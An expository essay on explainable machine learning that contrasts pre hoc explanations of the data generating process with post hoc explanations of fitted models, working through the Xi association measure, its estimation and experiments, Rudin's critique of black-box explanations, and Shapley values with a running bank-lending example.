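# Pre hoc explanations of the data generating process, and whether they should come before explanations of a black-box model

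## The data, the model and what an explanation can be about

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of predictive models understandable to people. Usually an analyst takes a finished model and works out which inputs drive its predictions. A pre hoc explanation, which the analyst calculates from the data before fitting any model, explains the data generating process (DGP), meaning whatever in the world produced the data. Researchers disagree about whether pre hoc explanations belong in XAI and whether they should come before explanations of the model.

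Most of the disagreement already turns up in an ordinary bank that wants to know which applicants will fail to repay a loan.

### Borrowers, records and a fitted function

People default because they lose a job, fall ill, get divorced, or have a loan whose interest rate doubles. This is the data generating process, and it happens whether or not the bank keeps records.

The bank does keep records, though, and these are the data. They form a table with one row for each past loan. Most columns are features, which hold what the bank knew when it lent the money, such as the borrower's income, age, existing debt and missed payments on earlier loans. The last column is the target, the real outcome that the bank wants to predict, and it records whether the borrower defaulted. The table leaves out most of the process that led to that outcome, including the divorce.

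Next the bank runs a learning algorithm on the table. The algorithm produces a function, the model, which turns a new applicant's features into a numerical prediction, say a 30% chance of default. Predictions and targets are easy to confuse because both concern default, but the target is whether a borrower defaulted, while the prediction is the model's output.

In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) write X for the features, Y for the target and P_XY for their joint distribution, i.e. how often each combination of feature values and outcome occurs. The true relation between features and target is f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average target among all cases with features x. The trained model is f̂, where the hat marks an estimate of f from a finite sample. If the bank codes default as 1 and repayment as 0, f(x) is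 the share of borrowers with features x who default. Suppose 12% of borrowers on a certain income with two missed payments default (f(x) = 0.12), but the model returns 30% for them (f̂(x) = 0.30). The 30% is a bad estimate, but it is what the model returns, so an explanation of the model has to account for 30% rather than 12%.

A bank can never observe f, but researchers who write the process themselves can see it along with the data and the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) used such simulations to test how well explanations of models match the relationships behind the data. For each of 81 datasets, the researchers chose a formula with plain, squared and interaction terms, drew 5,000 cases from it, trained models of several families on 80% of the cases and kept the best model. They varied the number of features, how strongly the features correlate, and how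 many squared and interaction terms the formula had.

The fitted function is often a black box. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, note that people call a model a black box either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated to understand. Here the term has the second meaning, a fitted model whose workings a person cannot follow directly. Whether a model is too complicated depends on who is looking at it, but a neural network is a clear case, because its weights don't correspond to anything about borrowers. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that a high value for a single weight may raise the result, lower it or have no effect, depending on the rest of the network.

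### Two senses of "data generating process"

Authors switch between a narrow sense of the term DGP, the joint probability distribution of features and target, and a wide sense, the causal mechanism that produces this distribution, including layoffs, illness, interest rates and the bank's own conduct. Molnar and colleagues, for example, write of the distribution "induced by" the process, which allows the wide sense, but a few pages later they use DGP in the narrow sense, for the function f.

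The difference matters when somebody wants to act. Suppose the bank phones every customer who misses a payment and offers easier terms, which works so well that these customers default less often than the rest. In the narrow sense, it is true that missed payments go with fewer defaults, and a model that relies on this will predict well. In the wide sense, missed payments are a symptom of trouble, and the phone call prevents the default. If the bank stops phoning, the pattern may well reverse. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a medical case of this kind, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care.

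*The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) argues that the narrow sense is not enough by itself. Unless a causal model leads from the "physical data generator" to the assumed distribution, the probability calculations have no connection to the world beyond the data at hand. Such a model must include selection. The bank knows who defaulted only among the applicants it accepted, so its table shows the distribution for people who had already passed a screening. An analyst can describe that distribution perfectly and still be wrong about applicants in general.

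### What an explanation explains

Every explanation has two parts, which philosophers call the explanandum (what is explained) and the explanans (what explains it). In "She defaulted because her employer closed", the default is the explanandum and the closure is the explanans. If the explanandum changes, the right explanans may change too.

That borrower's employer closed in March, her savings ran out in June, and she stopped paying. The bank's model had predicted the default a year earlier, from a table with no information about her employer. The closure explains why she defaulted, but the model returned a high number because she had opened three credit cards in a year and moved house twice. Both explanations are true, and neither corrects the other. If she had kept her job and repaid, there would have been no default to explain, but the explanation of the prediction would have been the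 same.

The bank also has to check the two answers differently. To test the answer about the model, it changes "three cards" to "none" and runs the function again. If the number falls, the cards mattered to the model. The bank can't test the other answer this way, because nobody can rerun her year with the employer still open. The test of the model doesn't settle that other answer either. An applicant who hears that her cards were the problem can cancel them, get the loan, and still default when she loses her job.

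In statistics, explaining has traditionally meant explaining the world. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), a widely read statement of that tradition, equates explaining with causal explanation. In the research it describes, scientists start with a theory and then test it with data and statistical models, although in practice they mostly test causal claims with models that capture only association. Much of XAI uses "explanation" to mean an account of a model. A statistician and an XAI engineer who both promise the bank an explanation of default may well be promising different things.

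### Pre hoc, post hoc and interpretable by design

Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*, draw the line by what goes into the calculation. An analyst gets a pre hoc explanation from the original data, features and true targets, without fitting a model. For a post hoc explanation the analyst needs a fitted model, and in their procedure its predictions take the place of the true targets. In the bank, measuring how strongly income goes with actual default is pre hoc, and measuring how strongly income goes with predicted default is post hoc. (Doing both with the same measure and comparing the results is what they call the Xi method.)

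*Statistics and explainability* (Ghidini, 2024) instead defines pre hoc explanations by their subject, as explanations devised specifically for the DGP. The two definitions usually cover the same explanations, but not always. For example, an economist who fits a complicated model to loan data and then probes it to learn about borrowers is trying to explain the DGP, but uses a fitted model to do so. From here on, a "pre hoc" explanation is one that is about the DGP and is calculated without a fitted model. Even then, a measure of association explains the DGP only in the narrow sense, since finding that low income is associated with default does not yet give a reason why anybody defaults.

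*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) describes post hoc explanation algorithms as statistics of functions. A statistic reduces a complicated object to one or a few numbers, as an average does to a dataset. On that account, a pre hoc explanation is a statistic of the data and a post hoc explanation is a statistic of f̂, though many post hoc methods also need some data because the analyst has to evaluate f̂ on some inputs.

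A model can also be interpretable by design, i.e. simple enough to be its own explanation. The usual name for this is ante hoc, which looks like a synonym for pre hoc and isn't one. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts the maths grades of students in Portugal, on a scale from 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. The fitted line is 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is how far a student's Portuguese grade lies above or below the average. Anyone can read off that one extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction. That is a complete account of the model, and there is very much a model. Whether it is also right about the students depends on whether the relation really is a straight line, among other assumptions. (A neural network with all the available features cut the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, so the line left a good deal out.)

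Sokol and Vogt find that authors use the label "ante hoc" inconsistently, sometimes for any transparent model and sometimes only for models that respect domain-specific constraints. A very large decision tree is transparent because every branch can be read, but nobody can understand the whole tree.

"Pre hoc" has competing uses too. Some machine-learning researchers use it for a training method in which they fit a transparent model to the data, freeze it, and then train the black box with a penalty for disagreeing with that model, which can then serve as the explanation. Here "pre" means before the black box has finished training, and the explanation is still of the black box. Others use the term for any work done before modelling. In *Notes on Explainability and Optimization*, a book for financial risk managers, Verda (2026) describes "pre-modeling" explainability as work that includes checking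 what each column means, finding errors, dropping useless columns and building more informative ones. Verda's sample table of gym customers lists one member as born in 1997 and aged 36, which cannot both be right in 2024. Banks should do this kind of checking, but a clean table does not explain why borrowers default.

### Where researchers disagree

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig compare two statements about what an explanation can be about. Lipton wrote in 2018 that an interpretation can be informative without explaining a model's inner workings, since the real goal might be to "explore the underlying structure of the data". Rudin wrote in 2019 that explanation refers to understanding how a model works, not how the world works. Boge and Mosig therefore distinguish a broad construal of XAI, which covers things related to a model, from a narrow one, which covers only the model and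 its outputs.

Everybody agrees that an explanation should be faithful, but that can mean faithful to the model or to the DGP. Watson (2022) called this problem ambiguous fidelity. A method can do well on one count and badly on the other, so researchers who never say which they want can argue without contradicting each other. Watson holds that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. If a refused applicant suspects that the bank's model penalises her ethnicity, the explanation has to be faithful to the model, however odd the model is. If the bank trusts its model and wants to know what drives defaults, the explanation has to be faithful to the DGP. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that suitable methods can be faithful to the DGP. But Watson reads the results causally, while they hold that without further assumptions an analyst learns only about associations, which belong to the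 DGP in the narrow sense.

There are three views on what XAI should explain. Some hold that it should describe the model and leave the study of borrowers to economists. Others care about the model because they can learn about the data generating process from a good one. Molnar and colleagues write that for a scientist, the model is "only the means to an end". Ghidini would explain the process first and the model second, partly because an analyst who already has an explanation of the process can see where the explanation of the model differs from it.

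They disagree partly about whether XAI should explain why people default. Those who think it should also disagree about how to do it. An analyst can explain a model, which may pick up patterns nobody thought to look for but adds errors of its own, or analyse the data directly and be limited to what is measurable there. It is also unclear what to do when the results conflict. If the pre hoc calculation ranks income first and the post hoc one ranks missed payments first, the bank's model may or may not be wrong. Ghidini reports that researchers often treat the explanation of the DGP as the ground truth against which to check the explanation of the model, but stops short of fully endorsing the idea.

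## How pre hoc explanations are calculated and compared with post hoc ones

If the bank ranks the features in its data by correlation and in its model by permutation importance (how much the model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature's values), the two rankings may differ even when nothing is wrong with the model. The Xi method of Borgonovo and colleagues avoids this by using the same measure of association for the data and the model.

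The method is designed for classification, where the target is a label such as "defaulted" or "repaid". Most of the mathematics is for finding a measure that suits labels.

### Measuring association with a label

Many measures of association need a numerical target, but labels often have no natural order. An analyst could sort pictures of cats, rabbits and tigers alphabetically or by word length, but either order would be meaningless. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore use only the share of cases that have each label.

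Suppose 12% of the bank's borrowers default. A quarter of borrowers have missed a payment before, and 30% of these default, compared with 6% of the rest. The measure has to capture how much the default rate changes once the bank knows whether a borrower has missed a payment.

The calculation needs a separation, written ζ (zeta), which is any function of two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Borgonovo and colleagues offer three separations. For example, a separation can compare the overall shares of a target's three labels, 1/3 each, with their shares in a group of cases, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

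- The 1-norm adds up the absolute differences, 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/12, which makes 1/3.
- The 2-norm adds up their squares, which makes 1/24.
- The Kuiper distance is the largest difference minus the smallest, 1/12 − (−1/6), or 1/4.

The measure of association for a feature is then the average separation over all the values of that feature:

ξ = E[ζ(p, pₓ)]

Here p is the distribution of the target among all cases, pₓ is its distribution among cases where the feature has the value x, and the average weights each x by how often it occurs. For missed payments, the 1-norm separation is 0.36 in the group that missed a payment (18 percentage points more defaults and 18 fewer repayments) and 0.12 in the other group. These groups make up a quarter and three quarters of the cases, so ξ = 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.18.

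ξ is zero if and only if the feature and the target are statistically independent. This is the zero-independence property, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi put on a list of requirements for measures of dependence in 1959. The proof is short. An average of numbers that are never negative can only be zero if all of them are (apart from values that occur with probability zero), so the target must have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. The ordinary correlation coefficient lacks this property. If the youngest and the oldest borrowers default most and the middle-aged least, the correlation between age and default can be exactly zero, while ξ is positive. But ξ = 0 only clears a feature taken alone, which may still matter in combination with another.

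However, ξ does not show whether an association is positive or negative. If the default rate among customers with a missed payment were 24 points lower than among the rest, instead of 24 points higher, as it might be once the bank starts phoning them, ξ would still be 0.18.

Its scale also depends on the target. When 12% of borrowers default, a feature that completely determined the outcome would reach only 0.42 on the 1-norm, so a value of 0.18 is over 40% of the maximum. An analyst therefore can't compare it directly with a value for a target whose labels are more evenly balanced.

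### An example with a known answer

Borgonovo and colleagues check their calculation on an artificial process simple enough to solve by hand. Its two features, X₁ and X₂, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if their sum is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, so the two labels are equally likely.

If X₁ has the value x, the label is 1 exactly when X₂ is at least 1 − x, and the probability of that is x. So the shares of the labels 0 and 1 are 1 − x and x, compared with 1/2 and 1/2 overall. The 1-norm separation is

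|1/2 − (1 − x)| + |1/2 − x| = |1 − 2x|

This is 1 at either end of the range, where X₁ nearly determines the label, and 0 when X₁ is 0.5, where both labels are equally likely. It changes linearly in between, so its average is 1/2. The 2-norm separation is 2(x − 1/2)², which averages 1/6. The Kuiper distance also gives 1/2. By symmetry, all three results also hold for X₂.

### Estimating the measure from a table

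The bank has no formula for its borrowers, only a table, and hardly any two borrowers in it have the same income. To get around this, the analyst cuts the range of the feature into K cells, say income bands, and treats all rows in a cell as if they shared a value. The estimate is

ξ̂ = Σ (N_k / N) · ζ(p̂, p̂_k)

where N is the number of rows, N_k the number in cell k, p̂ the shares of the labels in the whole table and p̂_k the shares in that cell. The idea goes back to Karl Pearson in 1905. For a categorical feature, the categories are the cells. For a continuous one, Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true ξ if the number of rows goes to infinity first and the number of cells afterwards.

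A real table has a fixed number of rows, so someone has to choose K. With 10,000 points from the artificial process, the estimates were stable between 20 and 900 cells, too low with fewer cells and too high with more.

With a single cell the estimate is always zero, because the shares in the cell are the shares in the whole table. With a few wide cells, real differences within each cell average out. How much this lowers the estimate depends on the separation. With the 2-norm, two equal cells would give 1/8 instead of 1/6 even with unlimited data, though ten would give 0.165. With the 1-norm, two equal cells give the correct 1/2 because |1 − 2x| is a straight line on each side of the middle, but an analyst with real data can't count on such a coincidence.

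Using too many cells is worse. If every row has its own cell, each cell contains only one label, and in this example its separation from an even split is 1. The estimate is then 1 for any feature, even a column of random numbers.

The range from 20 to 900 also holds only for features that matter. Suppose the analyst adds a third column unrelated to the label, so its true ξ is zero. With 25 cells of 400 points each, chance differences between the cells produce a 1-norm estimate of about 0.04 on average. With 900 cells of about 11 points each, the estimate is about 0.25, half the value for a feature that matters. The zero-independence property applies to the true ξ, but an estimate is almost never exactly zero. The bank would have to compare each column's estimate with the estimate for a shuffled copy of that column before calling a small value an association.

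Measuring two features jointly takes much more data than measuring one. With 25 cells per feature, a pair has 625 cells, so 10,000 rows provide an average of only 16 rows per cell. Each feature added to the group lowers that average further, but the total number of columns in the table does not affect it.

Borgonovo and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of an estimate. The analyst draws N rows from the table at random, putting each row back before drawing the next, and calculates ξ̂ on the new table using the same cells. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

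They also use the bootstrap to correct bias, but the formula in the article looks like a misprint. Suppose the true value is 0.50, the estimate is 0.52 and the bootstrap average is 0.54. The resampling has added 0.02, which suggests that the original sampling did the same. The usual correction therefore doubles the estimate and subtracts the bootstrap average, which gives 0.50. The article doubles the bootstrap average and subtracts the estimate, which gives 0.56. The same formula appears in Ghidini's (2024) doctoral thesis, *From post hoc explanations to Bayesian nonparametric models*, which has a chapter on the method. Both versions converge to the true value with enough data, but on a small table the printed one increases the bias.

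In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini says one benefit of such definitions is that we can check whether an explanation is wrong, which it is if its estimate fails to converge or does not come close enough to the true value. In the artificial process, for example, anyone can compare the estimates with 1/2 and 1/6. This checks only the calculation, and even a perfectly estimated ξ measures only the association between one feature and the target.

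### The second pass

After calculating ξ̂ for each feature with the true labels, the analyst fits a model and uses it to predict a label for each row of the table. The analyst then replaces the true labels with the predicted ones and calculates ξ̂ again for each feature. The first set of values is the pre hoc explanation and the second is the post hoc one. Borgonovo and colleagues also call them dataset explanations and prediction explanations. To study a single label, the analyst recodes the target as that label versus all the others and repeats both calculations.

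They suggest comparing the two sets in a plot, by a distance, or by rank. The simplest distance is the absolute difference between a feature's two values, averaged over all features. For ranks they use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the features are in the same order in both sets and −1 if the order is reversed. For a model that predicts well, a large gap would mean that the model is "not picking up the same statistical relationships present in the data". What counts as large depends on the application and the choice of separation measure, so they set no general threshold.

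The artificial process makes it easy to see what the comparison can detect. The table gives the 1-norm measures for the true labels and three invented models.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy | ξ for X₁ | ξ for X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Model: 1 if X₁ is at least 1/2 | 75% | 1 | 0 |
| Model: 1 if X₂ is at least X₁ | 50% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Model: 1 if X₁ + X₂ is below 1 | 0% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

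The method detects the model that ignores X₂, with a mean gap of 0.5, but misses the other two. One is no better than guessing and the other is wrong every time, yet their measures match those of the data exactly. Both get the direction of at least one feature wrong, which ξ doesn't measure. Borgonovo and colleagues do say that the comparison is meant for models that fit well, but then it is the accuracy check that would expose these two models, not the comparison.

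A gap doesn't prove that a model is bad, either. Suppose the analyst's table has no column for X₂. No model can then beat the rule "1 if X₁ is at least 1/2", which is right three times out of four. Its predictions give ξ = 1 for X₁, while the true targets give 1/2. The association with X₁ is stronger in the predictions because they depend on X₁ alone, while the true label also depends on X₂.

In the bank example, the post hoc measures could instead be smaller than the pre hoc ones. If no group of borrowers in the bank's records has a default rate above 50%, the most accurate labelling is "repaid" for everybody. All post hoc measures would then be zero, even though default depends on income and missed payments.

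When a model is very accurate, some agreement between the pre hoc and post hoc measures is automatic. Each wrong prediction moves one row from one label to another, which changes the overall shares and the shares within the cells, weighted by cell size, by at most 2/N each. A model that is wrong on 6% of the rows therefore can't shift the 1-norm measure of any feature by more than 0.24, and a model without errors can't shift it at all. Comparing the measures may therefore not catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk had picked up a pattern that was in the hospital's records, and if it had predicted every case in those records correctly, the two measures would have been identical.

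### Wine, clothing and scripture

Borgonovo and colleagues tried the method on a table, a set of images and a set of texts. Each time, they trained a model on part of the data and ran both passes on the rest, with ten cells per feature. These are the results for the 1-norm.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | Random forest | 66% | 0.955 | 0.034 |
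| Fashion MNIST | LeNet | 94% | 0.997 | 0.024 |
| Religious texts | Naive Bayes | 65% | 0.923 | 0.030 |

The wine data list eleven chemical properties, such as alcohol content and acidity, and a quality score. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, got the exact score right for 66% of the wines and came within one point for about 90%. Alcohol was the most important feature in both passes. Volatile acidity, density and chlorides came next, and pH, fixed acidity and residual sugar came last. With eleven features, a rank correlation of 0.955 is what five swaps between neighbours in the ranking would produce, so the two orders are very close. Intervals from 2,500 bootstrap samples were narrow. They cover only the choice of test wines, however, because the researchers did not train the forest anew each time. (The article puts the test set at 40% of 4,898 wines, which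 would be about 1,960, and later at 2,573, so nothing should rest on its size.)

They also ranked the features with permutation importance and with a measure based on the splits in the forest's trees. Both ranked alcohol first too, but their rank correlations with the two Xi passes were lower, between 0.71 and 0.81. Permutation importance ranked density much lower. This may be because alcohol is lighter than water, so density partly repeats the information in the alcohol column, and shuffling it does little harm to the forest's predictions. Measures of association give correlated features similar values even if only one of them matters.

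Permutation importance agreed slightly better with the pre hoc ranking (0.79) than with the post hoc one (0.71), which is surprising because it is a measure of the model. With only eleven features, I would not draw any conclusion from the difference.

The results for single scores show that the measure depends on how often the forest predicts a score. It almost never predicted a 4 or an 8, and for these scores every feature's association was close to zero. When nearly every entry in a score's column is "no", no feature can have a strong association with it, so these results don't show that chemistry is irrelevant to very good or very bad wine.

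Fashion MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, such as trousers, coats and sandals. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel is a feature. The model was LeNet, an early neural network for images, tested on 10,000 of the Fashion MNIST images. Heat maps of the two passes look almost the same. The most important pixels lie around the garment rather than at the centre, presumably because most garments cover the centre, so its brightness does little to distinguish the classes. For T-shirts, the important pixels are where long sleeves would be, and for trousers they are in the gap between the legs.

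This is the closest agreement of the three, and the least surprising. LeNet classified 94% of the images correctly, so its predicted labels are mostly the true labels. Pixels that are black in almost every image also score close to zero in both passes, whatever the model does, which raises the rank correlation.

In the third experiment, a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence, assigned excerpts to one of eight religious books, among them the Tao Te Ching, the Upanishads and the Book of Proverbs. The features were the counts of about 8,300 words. Permutation importance failed, returning zero for every word. Borgonovo and colleagues explain that one word among thousands hardly affects the error, and that shuffling a column made up almost entirely of zeros barely changes it. The Xi method did produce a ranking, which is an advantage for data of this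 kind.

Reading the list of important words as a summary of a book's themes, as the article does, is risky because ξ has no sign, so the list mixes words that count for a book with words that count against it. The top words for the Tao Te Ching and the Upanishads are "Tao" and "brahman", as expected, but the top two for the Buddhist text are "hath" and "thy". Most likely, these words rank highly because they mark an excerpt as coming from one of the biblical books and so count against Buddhism.

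The mean gap of 0.030 is not obviously small either. A word that occurs in one excerpt out of a hundred can't score above 0.04 on the 1-norm, however informative it is. For a vocabulary full of rare words, a gap of 0.030 could cover most of the range of possible scores.

Two of the three models in the experiments were wrong on about a third of the cases and still agreed closely with the data on which features matter. For the wines, this is partly because most errors were near misses, so strong wines still got high scores. That explanation doesn't apply to the texts. Agreement is evidently easy to achieve, which makes it a weak test of a model. A stronger trial would have included a model known to have learned something else, such as one trained on images with a telltale mark in the corner and then tested on images without it. None of the three experiments included such a model, so they don't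 show how often the method would detect one.

### Numerical targets

The bank may also want to predict how much money it will lose on a loan. Two losses are rarely equal to the cent, so the share of cases with each value is useless. Amounts do have an order, however, and the analyst can use F(y), the share of cases in which the target is at most y. For regression, as statisticians call the prediction of numbers, Borgonovo and colleagues suggest this measure among others:

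ξ = E[∫ (F(y) − Fₓ(y))² dF(y)]

For each loss threshold y and feature value x, the analyst calculates the share of loans with losses up to y, first among all loans and then among those where the feature equals x. The analyst then squares the difference between the two shares and averages the result over thresholds and feature values.

Up to a constant, this is the quantity behind a correlation coefficient that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee introduced in 2021. *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association* (2022) writes it as a ratio:

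∫ Var(P(Y ≥ t | X)) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{Y ≥ t}) dμ(t)

The denominator of Chatterjee's coefficient is the total variation in the event "the target is at least t", averaged over thresholds t, and the numerator is the part of that variation associated with the feature. The coefficient is 0 if the feature and the target are independent and 1 if the feature determines the target. If the target in the artificial process is the sum X₁ + X₂ rather than a label, the first formula gives 1/20 for each feature. The denominator is always 1/6 for a continuous target, so dividing by it gives a coefficient of 0.3.

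The coefficient is also easy to calculate without cells. The analyst sorts the rows by the feature, replaces the targets with their ranks from 1 to N, and adds up the absolute differences in rank between consecutive rows. If there are no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 3 × (sum of differences) / (N² − 1). When the feature matters, neighbouring rows have similar targets, so the differences are small.

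*The Xi Method* (Ghidini, 2023) extended the comparison of data and predictions to regression. The Python package *Xi* implements both the classification and regression versions. For classification, the user can set the number of cells separately for each feature, fix the number of rows per cell, or mark columns as categorical. For regression, the user can only enter one whole number. The package is advertised for post hoc explanations, and its example passes a model's predictions to the function that calculates the measures. Passing the true targets instead gives the pre hoc explanation.

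With numerical targets, the two passes differ even for an ideal model. A regression model usually predicts the average f(x), without the scatter around it. If the table contains only X₁ and the target is X₁ + X₂, the best prediction is X₁ + 1/2. Chatterjee's coefficient between X₁ and this prediction is 1, against 0.3 for the true target. Comparing ranks instead of values helps, but not always. Suppose self-employed borrowers cost the bank the same on average as employees, but with far more very small and very large losses. Self-employment then has a positive pre hoc measure, but a perfect model of the average loss would not use it.

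### The Xi–Lorenz method

In 2026, Giudici, Ghidini and Raffinetti proposed a variant that also gives pre hoc and post hoc explanations. Its name refers to the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of income goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of the population. Statisticians have since used generalisations of the curve, called Lorenz zonoids, to assess predictive models.

Giudici and colleagues present their method partly as a way to avoid the heavy computation that Shapley values require. Shapley values, the most common explanations that work for any model, measure a feature's average contribution over all the combinations of other features to which it could be added. The number of combinations doubles with each new feature, and 20 features have more than a million, so software usually has to approximate the values. Giudici and colleagues tested their method on simulated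 and real data and report that it is effective and improves on existing methods.

More interestingly, they argue that an analyst can evaluate the inputs before the model and the outputs after it to tell whether poor results come mainly from noisy, incomplete or biased data or from the model itself. This would help a bank decide whether to improve its records or its model.

Comparing the two passes can help locate faults in the model, but faults in the data are harder to find. If income is strongly associated with actual default but not with predicted default, the predictions lack a pattern that the records contain, and the model is the first place to look. A weak pre hoc association between income and default might mean that the bank recorded incomes carelessly, or that income matters little among the people it accepted. Biased records can also produce a strong association. If only one branch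 recorded late payers as defaulters, branch would look like an important feature in the first pass, and a model trained on the same records would reproduce the association in the second. The bank would discover the fault only by checking the records against what borrowers paid.

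## The view that explanations should describe only the model

Suppose the bank trains its model on the records in which one branch entered late payers as defaulters. A customer of that branch applies for a loan. She has a good income and has never missed a payment, but the model returns a high probability of default and the bank refuses her. Nobody can correct this without finding out that her branch was the reason, and they would not learn that from an explanation of why people default.

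In what Boge and Mosig call the narrow construal of XAI, explanations describe only the model. The argument for it is that when a bank acts on a model's prediction, an explanation of what the bank did has to name the features that affected the prediction, including any that should not have affected it.

### Who needs the actual reasons

An applicant may have a legal right to the actual reasons for a decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to state its main reasons. Under the official interpretation of this rule, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quotes in its *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender's real reason is missing from the sample form, the lender can't tick the closest one instead. According to the CFPB, such notices help to prevent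 and expose discrimination, and they let applicants improve their credit or get a lender's mistake corrected. If the model scored the branch, telling the applicant that people with low incomes default more often would be true but would serve none of these purposes.

Developers looking for faults in a model need to know the actual reasons for its predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network for x-ray images was picking up the word "portable", which describes the x-ray machine rather than the patient. An explanation that pointed to the lungs, because that is where the disease is, would have been medically sound but would have hidden the fault. Such an explanation can also omit a useful feature if it is a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the target but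 improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, distinguish explaining a decision, which means giving the actual reasons for it, from justifying it, which means giving good reasons. They complain that many researchers recommend a method because its pictures highlight the part of the object that a person would look at. Such pictures may persuade people to trust a model without showing how it works.

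Most tests of explanation methods now use the same standard. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish ground truth based on the process that produced the labels from ground truth based on the features that actually influence the prediction. They choose the second, "even if the model relies on spurious or undesirable correlations". To find the correct answer, they remove one part of an input, such as the wings of a drawn bird, and measure how much the model's output changes. They use artificial data because cutting part out of a real photograph leaves traces that may affect the output. Nine widely used methods showed significant limitations in this test.

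### Rudin's definition

Boge and Mosig take the narrow construal from Rudin's remark that "explanation" refers to how a model works, not how the world works. But Rudin is describing other people's usage there, and goes on to call it misleading. These people usually use the word for a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin would rather call the results "summary statistics" or "trends".

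Rudin argues that such an imitation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box everywhere, the bank could use the imitation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Even an imitation with the right outputs can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, with race among the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. In that case race would help to predict the scores without playing any part in calculating them. (Whether the scores treat black defendants unfairly is a separate question, since a model can do that without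 having race as an input.)

Rudin therefore concludes that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable by design. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Anyone can read the rules, so no second model is needed to explain them. Rudin agrees that an explanation must be faithful to the model, but thinks post hoc methods can't provide such an explanation.

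Rudin also cares about the world outside the model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from being able to read its models, repair the data and discover "false assumptions about the data generation process".

The argument that explanations must be wrong works against those that imitate a whole model, but many post hoc explanations don't try to do that. If the bank reports that the applicant's number would fall from 30% to 20% without her three new cards, the report can be exactly right even though it leaves out everything else. Freiesleben and König similarly argue that a simple explanation of a complicated model has to leave things out but can still be correct about the aspect it describes. However, it is difficult to know which aspect an explanation describes.

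### Sharing out the credit for a prediction

Shapley values are a good example. They divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. The idea comes from game theory, where the players join a team one at a time and each is credited with what the team gains when they join, averaged over all possible orders. With M features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

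where R runs through the M! orders, S_R is the set of features that come before i in that order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when the analyst knows only the features in S.

The Shapley formula doesn't specify what to assume about the unknown features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. For interventional Shapley values, the analyst draws the unknown features from their usual distribution regardless of the known values, which breaks any correlation between the known and unknown features. For observational Shapley values, the analyst draws them from their distribution among cases that share the known values, which keeps the correlation.

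Suppose a model has two inputs and returns the first one, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, which leaves a credit of 1 to divide between the inputs. The two options give these expected outputs.

| Known features | Correlation broken | Correlation kept |
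|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. If the analyst knows that x₂ is 1 and keeps its correlation with x₁, the best guess for x₁ and the expected output are both 0.8.

With the correlation broken, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ always adds 0, so their credits are 1 and 0. With the correlation kept, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.6. x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.4.

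Let x₁ be an applicant's debt and x₂ the number of credit cards. If the applicant cancels the cards but still owes the same amount, the model's output will not change, even though the second pair of credits suggests that the cards contributed 40% of the result.

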